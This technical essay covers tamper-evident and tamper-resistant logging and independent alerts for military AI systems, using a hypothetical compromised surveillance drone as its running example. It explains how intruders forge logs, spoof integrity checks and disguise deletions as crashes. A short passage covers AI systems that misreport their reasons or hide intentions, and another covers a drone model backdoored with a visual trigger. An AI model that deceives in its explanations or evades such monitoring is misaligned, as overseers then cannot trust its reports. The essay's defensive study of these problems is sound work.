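# Tamper-Resistant Records and Independent Alerts in Military AI Systems

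## Why a compromised system cannot be trusted to report on itself

Traceability is the ability to reconstruct what a system received, what it did, and on whose authority. Armed forces want it from their AI systems so they can find out why something went wrong and who is responsible, and official principles in the United States and NATO already call for it. Most of the evidence comes from the system itself, whose software keeps a log, attaches reasons to its outputs, and sends a warning when something looks wrong. This works tolerably well for breakdowns and honest mistakes. It fails when an attacker has taken over the computer, because the same computer runs the AI, keeps the log, and sends the warnings, so the attacker controls all three.

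Drones and other autonomous platforms carry their AI on board and can spend long stretches out of radio contact, while targeting decision support runs at headquarters on data from many sensors. The best-known example of the latter is Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reconstructs how it works. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video for potential targets and put a yellow box around each one. The user can pick a target, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and order the strike without leaving the program. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, any of which an investigator might later have to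 check.

Newer systems include software agents, which are programs, often built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks on a network with little supervision. The US Department of War's January 2026 press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, described a project named Agent Network as ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The department's later launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, was more cautious. It described agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, and it said the agents would not select or strike targets autonomously. Checking whether that limit held in a particular operation would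 require a reliable record.

### What should survive an attack

An audit record, or log, is a time-ordered list of events that lets someone check later what happened. An explanation is the reason the system states for an output, and may take the form of a sentence, a confidence score or a highlighted patch of an image. An alert is a warning that an attacker has got in. The simplest alert is a change in the health status, a short message that a computer sends about every second to report that it is working.

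An operator needs the alert within seconds and the explanation before approving anything, while an investigator may need the log two years later. Tests of US weapon systems have shown that even a correct warning can go unheeded. Human approval does not replace the alert, the explanation or the log. Anna Mysyshyn, an AI governance researcher from Ukraine, told a US congressional commission that an approval button "alone does not demonstrate the control", as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Mysyshyn complained that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or means to challenge a recommendation. To judge afterwards whether that was so, an investigator has to know what was on the screen and for how long, and this information usually comes from a log too.

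### A surveillance drone, and an intruder on board

A hypothetical surveillance drone with a simplified layout illustrates the problem. Its AI picks out vehicles in the camera's video and proposes them to an operator on the ground, a task close to what Maven's video models do. Two of the drone's five relevant parts are the monitored system and the recorder. The monitored system is the AI and the mission computer it runs on. The recorder is whatever stores the audit record, and in this basic version it is an ordinary drive plugged into the mission computer.

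| Part | Job | What an intruder with full control of the mission computer can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer | Runs the AI on the camera's video; writes the log, the stated reasons and the health status | Anything |
| Flight controller | A smaller, separate computer that keeps the aircraft stable and steers it between waypoints | Send it false waypoints; change its software only by finding a further flaw |
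| Recorder | Stores the log | Read, edit or delete every file |
| Radio link | Carries video, proposals and health status down, and the operator's commands up | Choose what goes down, but not recall what has already gone |
| Ground station | Shows the operator the video and the proposals; stores what arrives and what the operator approves | Feed it false data; alter its stored files only if the attack spreads across the link |

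Someone with full control of a computer, or root access, can change anything the operating system can change, including the logs. Suppose an intruder gains root access to the mission computer at 14:00. At 14:07 the camera passes over a bus, and the AI labels it correctly. Before the computer radios the proposal to the operator, the intruder's program changes the label to "military truck" and adds a matching reason: six wheels, canvas cover, travelling in convoy. The operator sees a box around a distant vehicle with a plausible label and approves the proposal.

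The same program then writes the log entry for 14:07 with the false label, replaces the saved camera frame with one of a real truck from earlier that morning, and keeps the health status green. To check that the mission computer is running the approved software, the ground station may request a hash of it (a short fingerprint of data that changes if any part of the data changes). The program then returns a stored copy of the approved version's hash. An investigator who later compares the log, the reason and the health status will find that they agree in every detail, but this is not evidence that they are true, because the same program wrote all three.

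Some evidence of the tampering can survive outside the compromised system. Altering live video is harder than changing a label, so the intruder may have left the video alone, and if the ground station saved it, the recording still shows the bus. The flight controller may also have its own record of where the aircraft was at 14:07, which the swapped frame would contradict. But this evidence depends on how the system happens to be laid out. If a drone processes its video on board and sends down only the proposals to save bandwidth, the ground station has no video to check.

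### What a takeover spoils and what it leaves

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) distinguishes log entries made before an attacker takes control of a computer from those made afterward, and later designs still follow this distinction. Once in control, the attacker can make the computer write anything to the log. Encryption and digital signatures don't help, because a valid signature proves only that someone with the key made the entry, and the attacker now has the key. However, a designer can protect entries made before the takeover so that the attacker can't change them unnoticed.

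A computer can protect the log entries it wrote before a break-in by sending copies to a trusted machine or by destroying the key that authenticated them. In the scheme that Schneier and Kelsey proposed, the computer authenticates each entry with a secret key, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and erases the old one. Anyone who has the current key can compute the next one, but nobody can feasibly work backwards. An intruder who steals the key at 14:00 can therefore forge entries from then on, but not earlier ones. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The trusted machine holds the first key, so it can recompute every later key and check every entry.

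The two cryptographers acknowledged that no cryptographic method can prevent an attacker from deleting entries. It can only reveal the deletion, and only when the computer next contacts the trusted machine. Preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They also conceded that a fast, reliable and permanent link to a trusted machine, which a drone under radio jamming lacks, would remove most of the problem because the computer could send every entry immediately.

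A log sealed this way is tamper-evident, meaning that the seal reveals changes but does not prevent them. A tamper-resistant log is difficult to change at all, usually because the attacker cannot reach it. An investigator with only a tamper-evident log may find that the entries for 14:07 are gone but have no clue to what they contained.

An attacker who takes over a system may also be able to alter records of events from just before the takeover. The tamper window is the time between an event and the moment its log entry is out of the attacker's reach. Common logging software queues events in memory and writes them to disk later, as Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), and an attacker who gains root access quickly enough can alter the queue. The entries at risk describe the break-in, so they are the ones an investigator wants most. Zhao and colleagues'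 design seals each entry immediately, and it depends on the assumption that the time between the attack and full control is long enough for this sealing but too short for queued entries to reach the disk.

Investigators also need to know when the takeover happened. In the drone's case, the log may be sound evidence up to 14:00 and worthless after that, but a competent intruder leaves no visible break in it, so investigators cannot tell a takeover at 14:00 from one at 09:00 or from none at all. An independent alert, meaning one whose sensor, logic and channel do not depend on the monitored system, would warn the operator at the time and later help investigators judge how much of the log to believe.

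Even a log with integrity, meaning that its entries are unaltered, can mislead if it is incomplete, meaning that entries that belong in it are missing. Entries can go missing without an attacker. When Zhao and colleagues put existing logging systems under heavy load, the systems lost between 31% and 98% of their entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents that detected every attempt in the paper's tests to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different versions of the history to different checkers. Yet the paper calls completeness an "explicit non-goal", because the recorder can provide evidence only of events that reach it. If the intruder on the drone stops the AI's real output from reaching the logging software, the seals on all the other entries stay valid.

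A computer can still usefully report its own overheating or a crashed program, and it may well catch an intruder who is clumsy or has not yet gained full control. But a clean report should not reassure the operator. Suppose a sound computer reports itself healthy in 98 out of 100 checks, with two false alarms, and a computer controlled by an intruder does so in all 100. A clean report then multiplies the odds of a takeover by 1.00/0.98, or about 1.02, which slightly strengthens the case for suspicion. An alarm is more informative, since most intruders would suppress it, although an enemy might fake one to get the drone grounded.

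### Six adversaries

How much of this machinery an attacker can reach depends on who the attacker is.

| Adversary | What it can reach | What usually stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder with full control of the computer | Every file, program and current key on that computer, and every message it sends from then on | Copies already sent elsewhere, keys already erased, devices with no data path from the computer |
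| Insider administrator | The same, often on several machines at once, including log servers and backups | Copies under another organization's control |
| Supply-chain implant | Whatever the infected part handles, from the first day of use, and the recorder too if it contains the same part | Devices built from different parts |
| Enemy who has captured the equipment | The hardware itself, with time to work on its storage, its chips and the keys inside them | Data sent out before the capture |
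| Operating force with something to hide | Everything it owns: recorder, keys, backups and the staff who run them | Copies that an outside body already holds |
| AI that misreports | Its own explanations, any log entries it composes, and any tool it has permission to use | Inputs and actions that separate equipment records |

The technical literature usually assumes a remote intruder, and there is a good argument for designing against ordinary break-ins first. In the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a committee advising on the testing of US Air Force AI judged that familiar threats, such as software flaws, insiders and weak supply chains, often outweigh newer attacks on AI models. An intruder who cannot forge old log entries may still delete them all, or falsify new ones before they leave the machine. *Accountability of Things* (2023), a logging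 design for networked smart devices, takes both possibilities into account. Devices that interact with the monitored one keep receipts, which remain valid even after an attacker has wiped every log. The drone's ground station could keep such receipts.

Administrators already have the passwords that an intruder has to steal. US prosecutors allege that Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases of government information in February 2025, on the day a government contractor fired him. According to the Justice Department, about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The department's charging document also alleges that he and his brother Sohaib deleted event logs and reinstalled the operating systems on their company laptops. If these allegations are true, hiding the traces took no special skill. A jury has since convicted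 Sohaib Akhter of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*.

A supply-chain implant is in place before the first log entry, so there are no records from before the compromise to preserve. The implant may arrive in an open-source component, as the National Academies committee warned, or it may be in the AI model itself. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a drone trained to work normally until it sees a certain visual marker, and then to malfunction or fail to engage. The committee considered it intractable to test a model against every possible trigger. Such a drone might keep an accurate log. The log would show that the AI proposed nothing at 14:07, but an investigator would need the saved camera frame to have a chance of noticing the marker.

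An enemy who captures a system has the hardware and the time to take it apart. *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) considers an adversary who has full control and possibly physical access, and who forges logs to hide or fake evidence. Faked evidence matters in war because an enemy could use a captured drone with a working key to forge a record of an attack on civilians that never took place. The paper's defense depends on one assumption, that the adversary cannot extract the keys from a hardware security module, a device built to keep them secret.

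The operating force is a difficult adversary because it buys the equipment and usually holds the records. Schneier and Kelsey considered an owner who wants to "rewrite history". A similar case in Britain involved an ordinary server. In 2016, while military police were investigating alleged murders in Afghanistan, a contractor working for UK Special Forces ran a program on the server to permanently erase previously deleted files. The BBC reported that the police had given explicit instructions not to touch the data until they could copy it. According to The Independent, investigators long believed the loss "irreversible", until a public inquiry learned in December 2023 that back-up drives existed. The Afghanistan Inquiry's *IIA Update November 2025* (2025) reports terabytes of material on them. Whatever the motive for the erasure, the drives had remained at special forces locations, so the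 force whose conduct was in question had custody of the only known copies. Sealing the files would have revealed that data was missing but would not have restored it.

An AI can misreport its reasons without anyone breaking into the system, because it writes the explanation itself. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents, meaning systems that have developed goals their developers did not intend, among the actors who might tamper with AI, and they cite research in which existing models hid their intentions. The explanation can also be false without any intent to deceive. The drone's AI may have picked out a vehicle because of its shadow and then produced a sentence about its wheels, and a sealed log would preserve that false explanation. An investigator could still compare the camera frame the AI received with the proposal it produced, provided that something other than the AI recorded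 both.

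## Sealing log entries so that changes can be detected

A seal on a log entry is a short value that an auditor can recompute later, so that an altered entry no longer matches its seal. A plain hash of each entry would be the simplest seal, but it achieves little. An intruder who edits an entry can hash the new text as easily as the computer hashed the old one, and can drop or reorder entries without causing any mismatch. Designers therefore link the hashes into a chain, in which each hash covers the new entry together with the previous hash:

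hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros.

### Four entries from the drone

Suppose the drone's mission computer logged four events before the intruder gained root access at 14:00.

| Entry | Time | Event | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 13:55 | Aircraft reached waypoint 6 | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ m₁) |
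| m₂ | 13:57 | Unknown program arrived over the radio link | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ m₂) |
| m₃ | 13:58 | AI proposed a vehicle, "white van" | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ m₃) |
| m₄ | 13:59 | Operator rejected the proposal | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ m₄) |

The second entry is a trace of the break-in, so the intruder changes it to "Map update arrived over the radio link". To check an entry, an auditor joins it to the previous entry's stored hash, hashes the result, and compares that with the entry's own stored hash. Which check fails depends on how many of the stored hashes the intruder has recomputed.

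| What the intruder rewrites | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₂ only | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| m₂ and h₂ | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| m₂, h₂ and h₃ | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| m₂, h₂, h₃ and h₄ | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Each time the intruder recomputes a hash, the mismatch moves to the next entry, until the last hash is recomputed and no mismatch remains. The hash function is public, so the intruder needs no secret, and an ordinary laptop can rehash a million short entries in about a second. Anyone who recorded the original final hash, h₄, somewhere else can still detect the change, because that hash depends on every entry before it and the rewritten log ends in a different value. A computer that is out of contact cannot send h₄ to anyone, so its seals need a secret that the intruder cannot get.

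### Keys that the computer forgets

A message authentication code, or tag, is a short value computed from an entry and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right tag for a new text. Keeping one key on the mission computer would be useless, since the intruder would find it there. The forward-secure scheme of Schneier and Kelsey avoids this by replacing the key after every entry, and the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a similar design, also in the late 1990s. In symbols:

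tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, mᵢ), then kᵢ₊₁ = F(kᵢ), then erase kᵢ

F is a one-way function, such as a hash. At 14:00 the drone's computer holds only k₅, but the altered second entry needs a tag made with k₂, which is three steps earlier and no longer stored.

Schneier and Kelsey combined both ideas by computing the tag over the chain's current hash, so that one valid tag authenticates every entry up to that point. In their scheme, the computer also registers the log's first key with the trusted machine at the start, so an intruder cannot delete the whole file and pretend that no log ever existed. They noted that an intruder who takes control after the computer writes an entry, but before it replaces the key, can still alter that one entry.

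Bellare and Yee's design has a wider gap. Hoang, Wu and Yuan explain in *Faster Yet Safer* that it changes the key at intervals, and all entries within an interval share a key. An intruder who breaks in halfway through an interval gets the key used for every entry since the interval began, probably including those that recorded the break-in. Later designs therefore use each key for a single entry.

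All of this depends on the computer erasing its old keys, which is hard to ensure. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, may remove the command that overwrites a key because nothing reads that memory afterwards. Mishra and Sekar point out in *Sealing the Window* that the operating system can also move a page of memory without clearing the old copy. Solid-state storage is worse, since overwriting a file there may leave the old data in place. If an enemy captures a drone and recovers a single old key from its storage chips, they can compute every later key and rewrite the log from that entry onward.

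*SealFS* (Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz, 2021) limits that damage by using keys that are not derived from one another. The system, designed partly for robots working out of contact, starts with a long file of random data and a copy on a USB stick, which the administrator locks away. For each write to the log, it uses the next 20 bytes of the file as the key and then overwrites them. A recovered key exposes only one write. The keys take up storage, but a 32-gigabyte stick holds enough for about 1.6 billion writes. Erasing used keys is still a concern, and *SealFS* calls it "arguably the weakest point of the system".

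### Cutting off the end of the log

Separate tags leave the log open to a truncation attack, in which an intruder deletes the last entries along with their tags. If m₂, m₃ and m₄ are deleted, the remaining log looks like one that stopped at 13:55. An auditor can detect the deletion if the computer goes on writing, because the next entry will carry a tag made with k₅ instead of k₂. To make sure there is a next entry, the auditor can ask the computer to seal a known message just before each inspection. Schneier and Kelsey's finished logs also end with a special closing entry, which an intruder cannot forge at an earlier point. Neither measure helps much with a log recovered from a wreck, because the log has no closing entry and the computer can no longer answer requests.

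Hoang and colleagues' QuickLog2 deals with truncation by keeping one running tag for the whole log. After four entries it is

T₄ = t₁ ⊕ t₂ ⊕ t₃ ⊕ t₄

where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, in such a way that combining with the same string twice cancels it out. The computer stores only the running tag and discards the separate ones. To make the log end at m₁, the intruder has to turn T₄ back into T₁, which means cancelling t₂, t₃ and t₄, and the keys that would reproduce them no longer exist. The method works only if each key seals a single entry. If two entries shared a key, an intruder could swap them without changing the total.

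With a single running tag, however, one altered character makes a whole day's log fail, and the auditor cannot tell where the alteration is. To locate alterations more precisely, Nitro, the sealing system that Zhao and colleagues presented in 2025, periodically saves a copy of the running tag to disk as a checkpoint. Readable checkpoints would bring the truncation attack back, because an intruder could cut the log after m₁ and replace the current tag with the old T₁ from the disk. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, is open to this attack because it stores its tags unencrypted.

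Nitro encrypts each checkpoint by combining it with a secret mask, which the computer derives from its current secret state. The computer then replaces that state, so an intruder who arrives at 14:00 cannot work out the 13:55 mask or read the old tag. The auditor, who has the starting secrets, recomputes everything and looks for the latest checkpoint that still matches. All entries up to that checkpoint are sound. An intruder can still wipe the checkpoints along with the log, so Zhao and colleagues think checkpoints are mainly useful when combined with a store that nobody can overwrite, such as the separate logging device HardLog.

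Forward-secure sealing is also available outside research settings. Axoflow's *The secure-logging manual page* describes a module for the company's logging program that encrypts each record with a single-use key and protects the integrity of the whole log.

### Sealing at full speed

A seal protects the traces of a break-in only if the computer applies it before the intruder gains root access, which can happen within milliseconds. Mishra and Sekar looked at 15 recent Linux flaws that let an ordinary user become root. With the three fastest, an attack took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to shutting down the logging program. QuickLog2 computes a seal for a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, roughly 1/40,000 of the time the fastest attack took.

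Sealing log entries securely is difficult because there are so many of them and because of when the computer seals them. Operating-system logs record system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. A busy machine can make hundreds of thousands of these calls per second. Secure logging software used to seal entries only after they had left the queue in memory, so they could be altered throughout the tamper window. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated an attack that exploited this window and, according to Hoang and colleagues, broke every secure logging system then available for Linux.

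Paccagnella's team responded with KennyLoggings, which applies the seal inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, before an entry joins the queue. To save time, it prepares 200,000 keys in advance. In the team's own tests, it slowed log-heavy programs by 8% to 11%, and its tags increased storage by about 5%. The keys take up 3.2 megabytes of memory, while QuickLog2 needs only 48 bytes. This leaves KennyLoggings with much more secret material to protect from an attacker who can read fragments of memory before gaining full control.

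Mishra and Sekar got much worse results when they tested both systems on a 12-core desktop processor. With the load set for a single core, programs ran 6 to 10 times slower on average. With eight cores in use, the added running time reached about 3,000%. They could reproduce figures near the original 10% by lowering the load to what the original papers had used, which in one QuickLog2 test was about 4,000 events per second. Both sets of measurements can therefore be right. The overhead rises sharply with load because all the cores must use the same chain of keys, one at a time.

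Nitro gives each processor core its own key and running tag, so that the cores can seal entries at the same time. It also packs entries tightly, which leaves less data to seal. In a simulation of a mail server, the average entry took up 24 bytes, compared with 850 in Linux's standard format. Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 cores and 300 gigabytes of memory, using seven stress tests that included the mail server and compiling the Linux kernel. They repeated each experiment 30 times. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in the stress tests, and 2 to 10 times better with everyday software such as a web browser. The researchers also counted how many entries each system dropped under their heaviest load, 16 threads.

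| System | Does it seal entries? | Log data lost across the seven stress tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's seals added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

The loss of 31% to 98% that the paper reports for other systems thus comes from QuickLog2 alone, which lost over 90% in six of the seven tests. QuickLog2 runs on top of Linux's standard audit software, which discards entries under load. eAudit, a fast logger without seals, is a more informative comparison. When Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's cryptography to it, its losses rose about tenfold or more in every test where it had already lost entries. Sealing a log properly seems to require designing the logger around the seals.

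These results do not transfer directly to a drone. A mission computer may have only a few cores, which reduces the benefit of sealing in parallel, although it probably also logs far fewer events than a server in a stress test. To gain speed, Nitro also keeps sealed entries in memory longer, since changes to them can be detected, and writes to disk about once a second. An intruder who arrives within that second can still wipe the entries. Mishra and Sekar's own system, WinSeal, sends entries to a remote server within about 5 milliseconds on average. Its seals added 5.5% to running time and brought the total overhead of logging to 15%.

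### Checking a log without being able to forge it

Tags do not protect a log from whoever holds the first key, because the holder can forge any entry as well as check the log. If the force that flew the drone keeps the key, a court or an allied government has to trust the force's assurance that nobody used it to rewrite the log.

Digital signatures remove this problem because a private key makes the signature and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but they are slow. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of signatures by using an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the operating system cannot read. The system hashes each event inside the enclave and produces a signature only when an auditor asks for one. It handled about 1.09 million events per second, compared with 1,266 for an earlier enclave design on the same hardware, and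 slowed demanding programs by 2% to 7%. In a network of 100 computers that audited one another at random, the audits added 3% to network traffic.

An outside expert could check a Custos log without receiving any secret. But the prototype takes its events from Linux's standard audit software, where they wait in the vulnerable queue before reaching the enclave. It also requires a processor with an enclave, and Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz point out that attackers have broken such hardware.

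Outsiders can do without secrets and special hardware if they receive hashes of the log while it is still honest. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this practical for long logs. The computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. For the drone's four entries:

- a = H(m₁), b = H(m₂), c = H(m₃), d = H(m₄)
- P = H(a ‖ b), Q = H(c ‖ d)
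- R = H(P ‖ Q), which is the root

To show that m₂ is in the log, the computer hands over m₂ with a and Q. The checker hashes m₂ to get b, combines a and b into P, combines P and Q, and compares the result with R. This is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't reveal the other entries. Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. In a log of a million entries, it takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. With a hash chain, proving that an early entry is in the log takes one hash for every later entry, which could be 32 megabytes in a log of that size.

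The computer scientists Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach adapted these trees to logs that keep growing. Their design adds the consistency proof, which shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the ground station received P at 13:57, when the log had two entries and P was the root. At 13:59 it receives the new root R, and the computer supplies Q as proof. If H(P ‖ Q) equals R, the first two entries have not changed. An intruder who rewrites m₂ and rebuilds the tree gets a different P, and no one could feasibly find a Q that hashes with the old P to give the new root. The number of hashes in the proof also grows only logarithmically with the length of the log.

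Storing a root with an outside party is called anchoring. It suits a drone with a poor radio link, because one 32-byte root per minute comes to about 46 kilobytes a day. It also suits armed forces that do not want to share the log itself, because outsiders cannot recover entries from a hash. Short, predictable entries need added random data, however, or an outsider could guess them and test the guesses against the hash. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines could also anchor each other's logs. When two drones meet, for example, they could exchange current hashes and each record the other's, so that rewriting one log unnoticed would require altering the other too. For starting a log, Schneier and Kelsey also considered reading a hash shortened to 20 digits over a voice line.

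An intruder can change anything logged since the last root was sent unless evolving keys also protect it. Anchoring more often leaves fewer entries exposed, but the remaining exposure is a good reason to use both methods. Outside parties must also compare roots with each other, or a compromised computer could show each of them a different history. Anchoring preserves false entries as well as true ones, so a root sent at 14:10 would preserve the false "military truck" entry from 14:07.

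### Missing entries and planted ones

An intruder who cannot edit the log without being detected may delete it instead. Mishra and Sekar point out that analysts then have no record of how the intruder got in, so the same attack may work again, or of what the intruder touched, so they have to treat every file on the computer as suspect. They see deterrence as the main benefit of tamper detection. Because deleting traces is certain to raise an alarm, an intruder may prefer to leave them and risk analysts finding them. This reasoning applies better to a spy who wants to stay inside a network for months than to an attacker who needs to control a drone for ten minutes.

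Other events never reach the log. Nitro records 68 kinds of system call, but "bus" can be changed to "military truck" in the AI program's own memory without any of them. Before sealing, a variant called Nitro-R also discards entries that repeat another from the previous second, which reduced the runtime overhead by a further 34% on average. This may be sensible for a server, but whoever configures the filter has to decide in advance which entries an investigator won't need.

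A sealed log can also mislead investigators about when the takeover happened. Schneier and Kelsey warned that an intruder who got in without leaving a trace could, hours later, write validly sealed entries about an invented attack. If the drone's log showed a break-in at 16:00, an investigator might trust every earlier entry, including those the intruder had written over the previous two hours.

### When a crash looks like an attack

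Seals can fail even without an intruder. To add an entry, the computer must store the entry and its tag, save the new key and erase the old one. Some of these changes stay briefly in temporary memory before they reach the disk, and if the power fails then, the log and the keys no longer match. Heavy load can cause a similar mismatch by making the system drop entries. In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, one dropped entry leaves the auditor with the wrong keys for all later entries, so every later check fails. WinSeal avoids this problem by numbering its entries.

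Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz admit that when SealFS cannot verify a log after a crash, the crash is "indistinguishable from an attack". Their system can force every seal and key change onto the disk immediately, which shortens the time during which a crash can cause this problem but slows logging drastically. Drones lose power, land hard and get shot down, so sudden shutdowns are fairly common. Suppose that 2% of flights end in a sudden loss of power, that half of these leave a log that fails its checks, and that an intruder tampers with the log on one flight in 1,000. Out of 1,000 flights, ten logs then fail by accident and one because of an attack. Staff who investigate the first few failures and find flat batteries may not look closely at the failure caused by the attack.

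If auditors tolerate some damage at the end of a log after a crash, attackers can exploit that tolerance. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) describes an intruder who deletes the incriminating entries and then crashes the machine to make the loss look like the result of a power failure. Its solution, SLiC, encrypts each entry and writes it to a position in the file that looks random. The intruder cannot tell which entry is which, so they can only delete blindly. The auditor can recompute the positions and distinguish a real crash, which removes the latest events, from an attack, which leaves gaps throughout the log.

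SLiC assumes that the intruder sees the file only once. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) showed that an insider who can watch the file after every new entry learns where each one went. Searching a SLiC log for a keyword also requires decrypting and reordering the whole log. The paper's alternative leaves the entries readable and in order, and uses two keys, one that changes with every entry and one that changes at random moments. An intruder who restores an earlier version of the log does not know whether the second key has changed since then. If it has, the key will not match the shortened log. The method needs a small memory that the intruder cannot read before taking over the system. It ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer closer to a drone's hardware than a 36-core server, and was considerably faster than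 SLiC. In *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (2019), Blass and Noubir tried to combine tamper evidence with the recovery of log data after a crash.

Even if the difference can be detected afterwards, the machine needs a rule for what to do at the time. After a failed check, SealFS requires an administrator to inspect the system and set up new keys before any program restarts. A drone that reboots in mid-air has no administrator on board, so its designers must decide beforehand whether it should start a new log and carry on, or turn back.

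## Keeping the record where the monitored system cannot reach it

A seal cannot restore deleted entries, so designers also put the recorder where an intruder with full control of the monitored system cannot overwrite the record. How well this works depends on what separates the recorder from that system and how quickly each entry reaches the recorder.

### Five degrees of separation

| Where the recorder runs | What an intruder with root access must still break | What it shares with the monitored system |
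|---|---|---|
| In another process on the same computer | Nothing | Everything, including processor, storage, power and clock |
| In a more privileged layer of the same processor | The software that runs that layer | Processor, memory chips, firmware, power, supplier, maintenance staff |
| On a separate device with an ordinary data cable | The device's own software, through the messages it accepts | Data cable; often power, supplier and maintenance staff |
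| On a separate device behind a one-way link | The same software, but without seeing any reply | Often power, supplier and maintenance staff |
| At a remote site | The remote server, or the account of someone who runs it | Radio link; often supplier and administrators |

In ordinary Linux logging, the kernel passes each entry to a separate logging program, which stores it in files that only root may change. This protects the log from a faulty AI program or an intruder with an ordinary user account, but not from a program or intruder with root access.

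Root access has limits, however, because a processor can run some software at a level that the operating system cannot alter. A hypervisor, for example, runs beneath operating systems and controls which memory and devices each of them can use. Many Arm processors also have a protected mode called TrustZone. If the drone's recorder ran in either of these layers, the processor would block the intruder's attempts to overwrite the log unless the intruder found another flaw to exploit.

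A separate device has its own processor, memory and storage, so the intruder can reach it only through the cable that delivers the entries. Its safety depends on which messages it accepts. The ordinary drive in the drone's basic layout accepts commands to overwrite files, so it gives no protection even though it is separate hardware. The device also needs its own clock; otherwise it has to store whatever time the mission computer supplies. And if the mission computer controls the device's power, the intruder can switch it off.

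A one-way link, often called a data diode, removes the return path. In a common design, an optical fibre has only a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no signal can travel back. An intruder can still send malformed entries in the hope of taking over the recorder, but gets no reply and cannot read the log or copy its keys. The drawback is that the mission computer gets no confirmation that an entry arrived, so it has to number its entries and send them more than once. Investigators also need a separate socket to read the log.

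Log entries that have reached a remote site are safe even if the enemy captures the drone, but sending them takes bandwidth. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) reports that an office computer produces up to a gigabyte of logs a day, which averages about 93 kilobits per second. A busy computer that logs every system call can produce over 2 gigabytes in a minute, or more than 300 megabits per second, which many drone radios could not carry even if they sent no video. A log server at headquarters is also less independent if the same administrators manage it and the mission computers, because one stolen password may give access to both.

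### How long an entry stays exposed

The safest way to shorten the tamper window is to delay each event until the recorder has received its entry. This is slow because each transfer has a fixed overhead. The USB connection that Ahmad and colleagues measured could carry about 12,000 small blocks a second when it sent them one at a time, which is far too few for a busy machine. In batches of 2,000, it could carry 489,000 a second.

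Their system, HardLog, delays only critical events. It treats 11 system calls as critical, including those that start a program or change permissions, because attackers usually need one of them to run their own code. Before a critical call can proceed, the computer sends all pending log entries to the recorder and waits for confirmation. Other events, such as reading a file, proceed immediately, and their entries follow in batches.

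The size of a batch determines the longest delay for an ordinary entry:

d = 2t + c

Here t is the time needed to send a full buffer, and c is the time the computer needs to interrupt other work. The factor of two is there because an entry that arrives just after a transfer has begun must wait for that transfer and then for its own. With a 1-megabyte buffer, t was about 6 milliseconds. Ahmad and colleagues ran 12 threads that made system calls as fast as they could. They repeated the test 1,000 times, and the delay always stayed below 15 milliseconds. With a 10-megabyte buffer, it reached 83 milliseconds.

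The prototype recorder was a single-board computer with a solid-state drive, which together cost $120. It adds new entries to the end of the log and deletes old ones only on an authenticated command from the administrator. It has its own power supply, although a capacitor that lasts about a second would be enough to save the entries still in its memory. On average, HardLog slowed eight common programs by 6.3%, compared with 9.5% for Linux's standard audit software. The slowdown varied widely, and Redis, a database that makes many system calls, ran 48% slower.

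Two features of the recorder that work in an office would cause problems on a drone. First, when the recorder is full, the computer pauses any program that would create new entries until an administrator makes room. An office administrator has months to do this, but a mission computer that froze in flight could endanger the aircraft, so the designers would have to accept lost entries instead. Second, the administrator reads the log through the monitored computer. An intruder on that computer cannot forge what the recorder sends, but can block it until someone physically collects the device.

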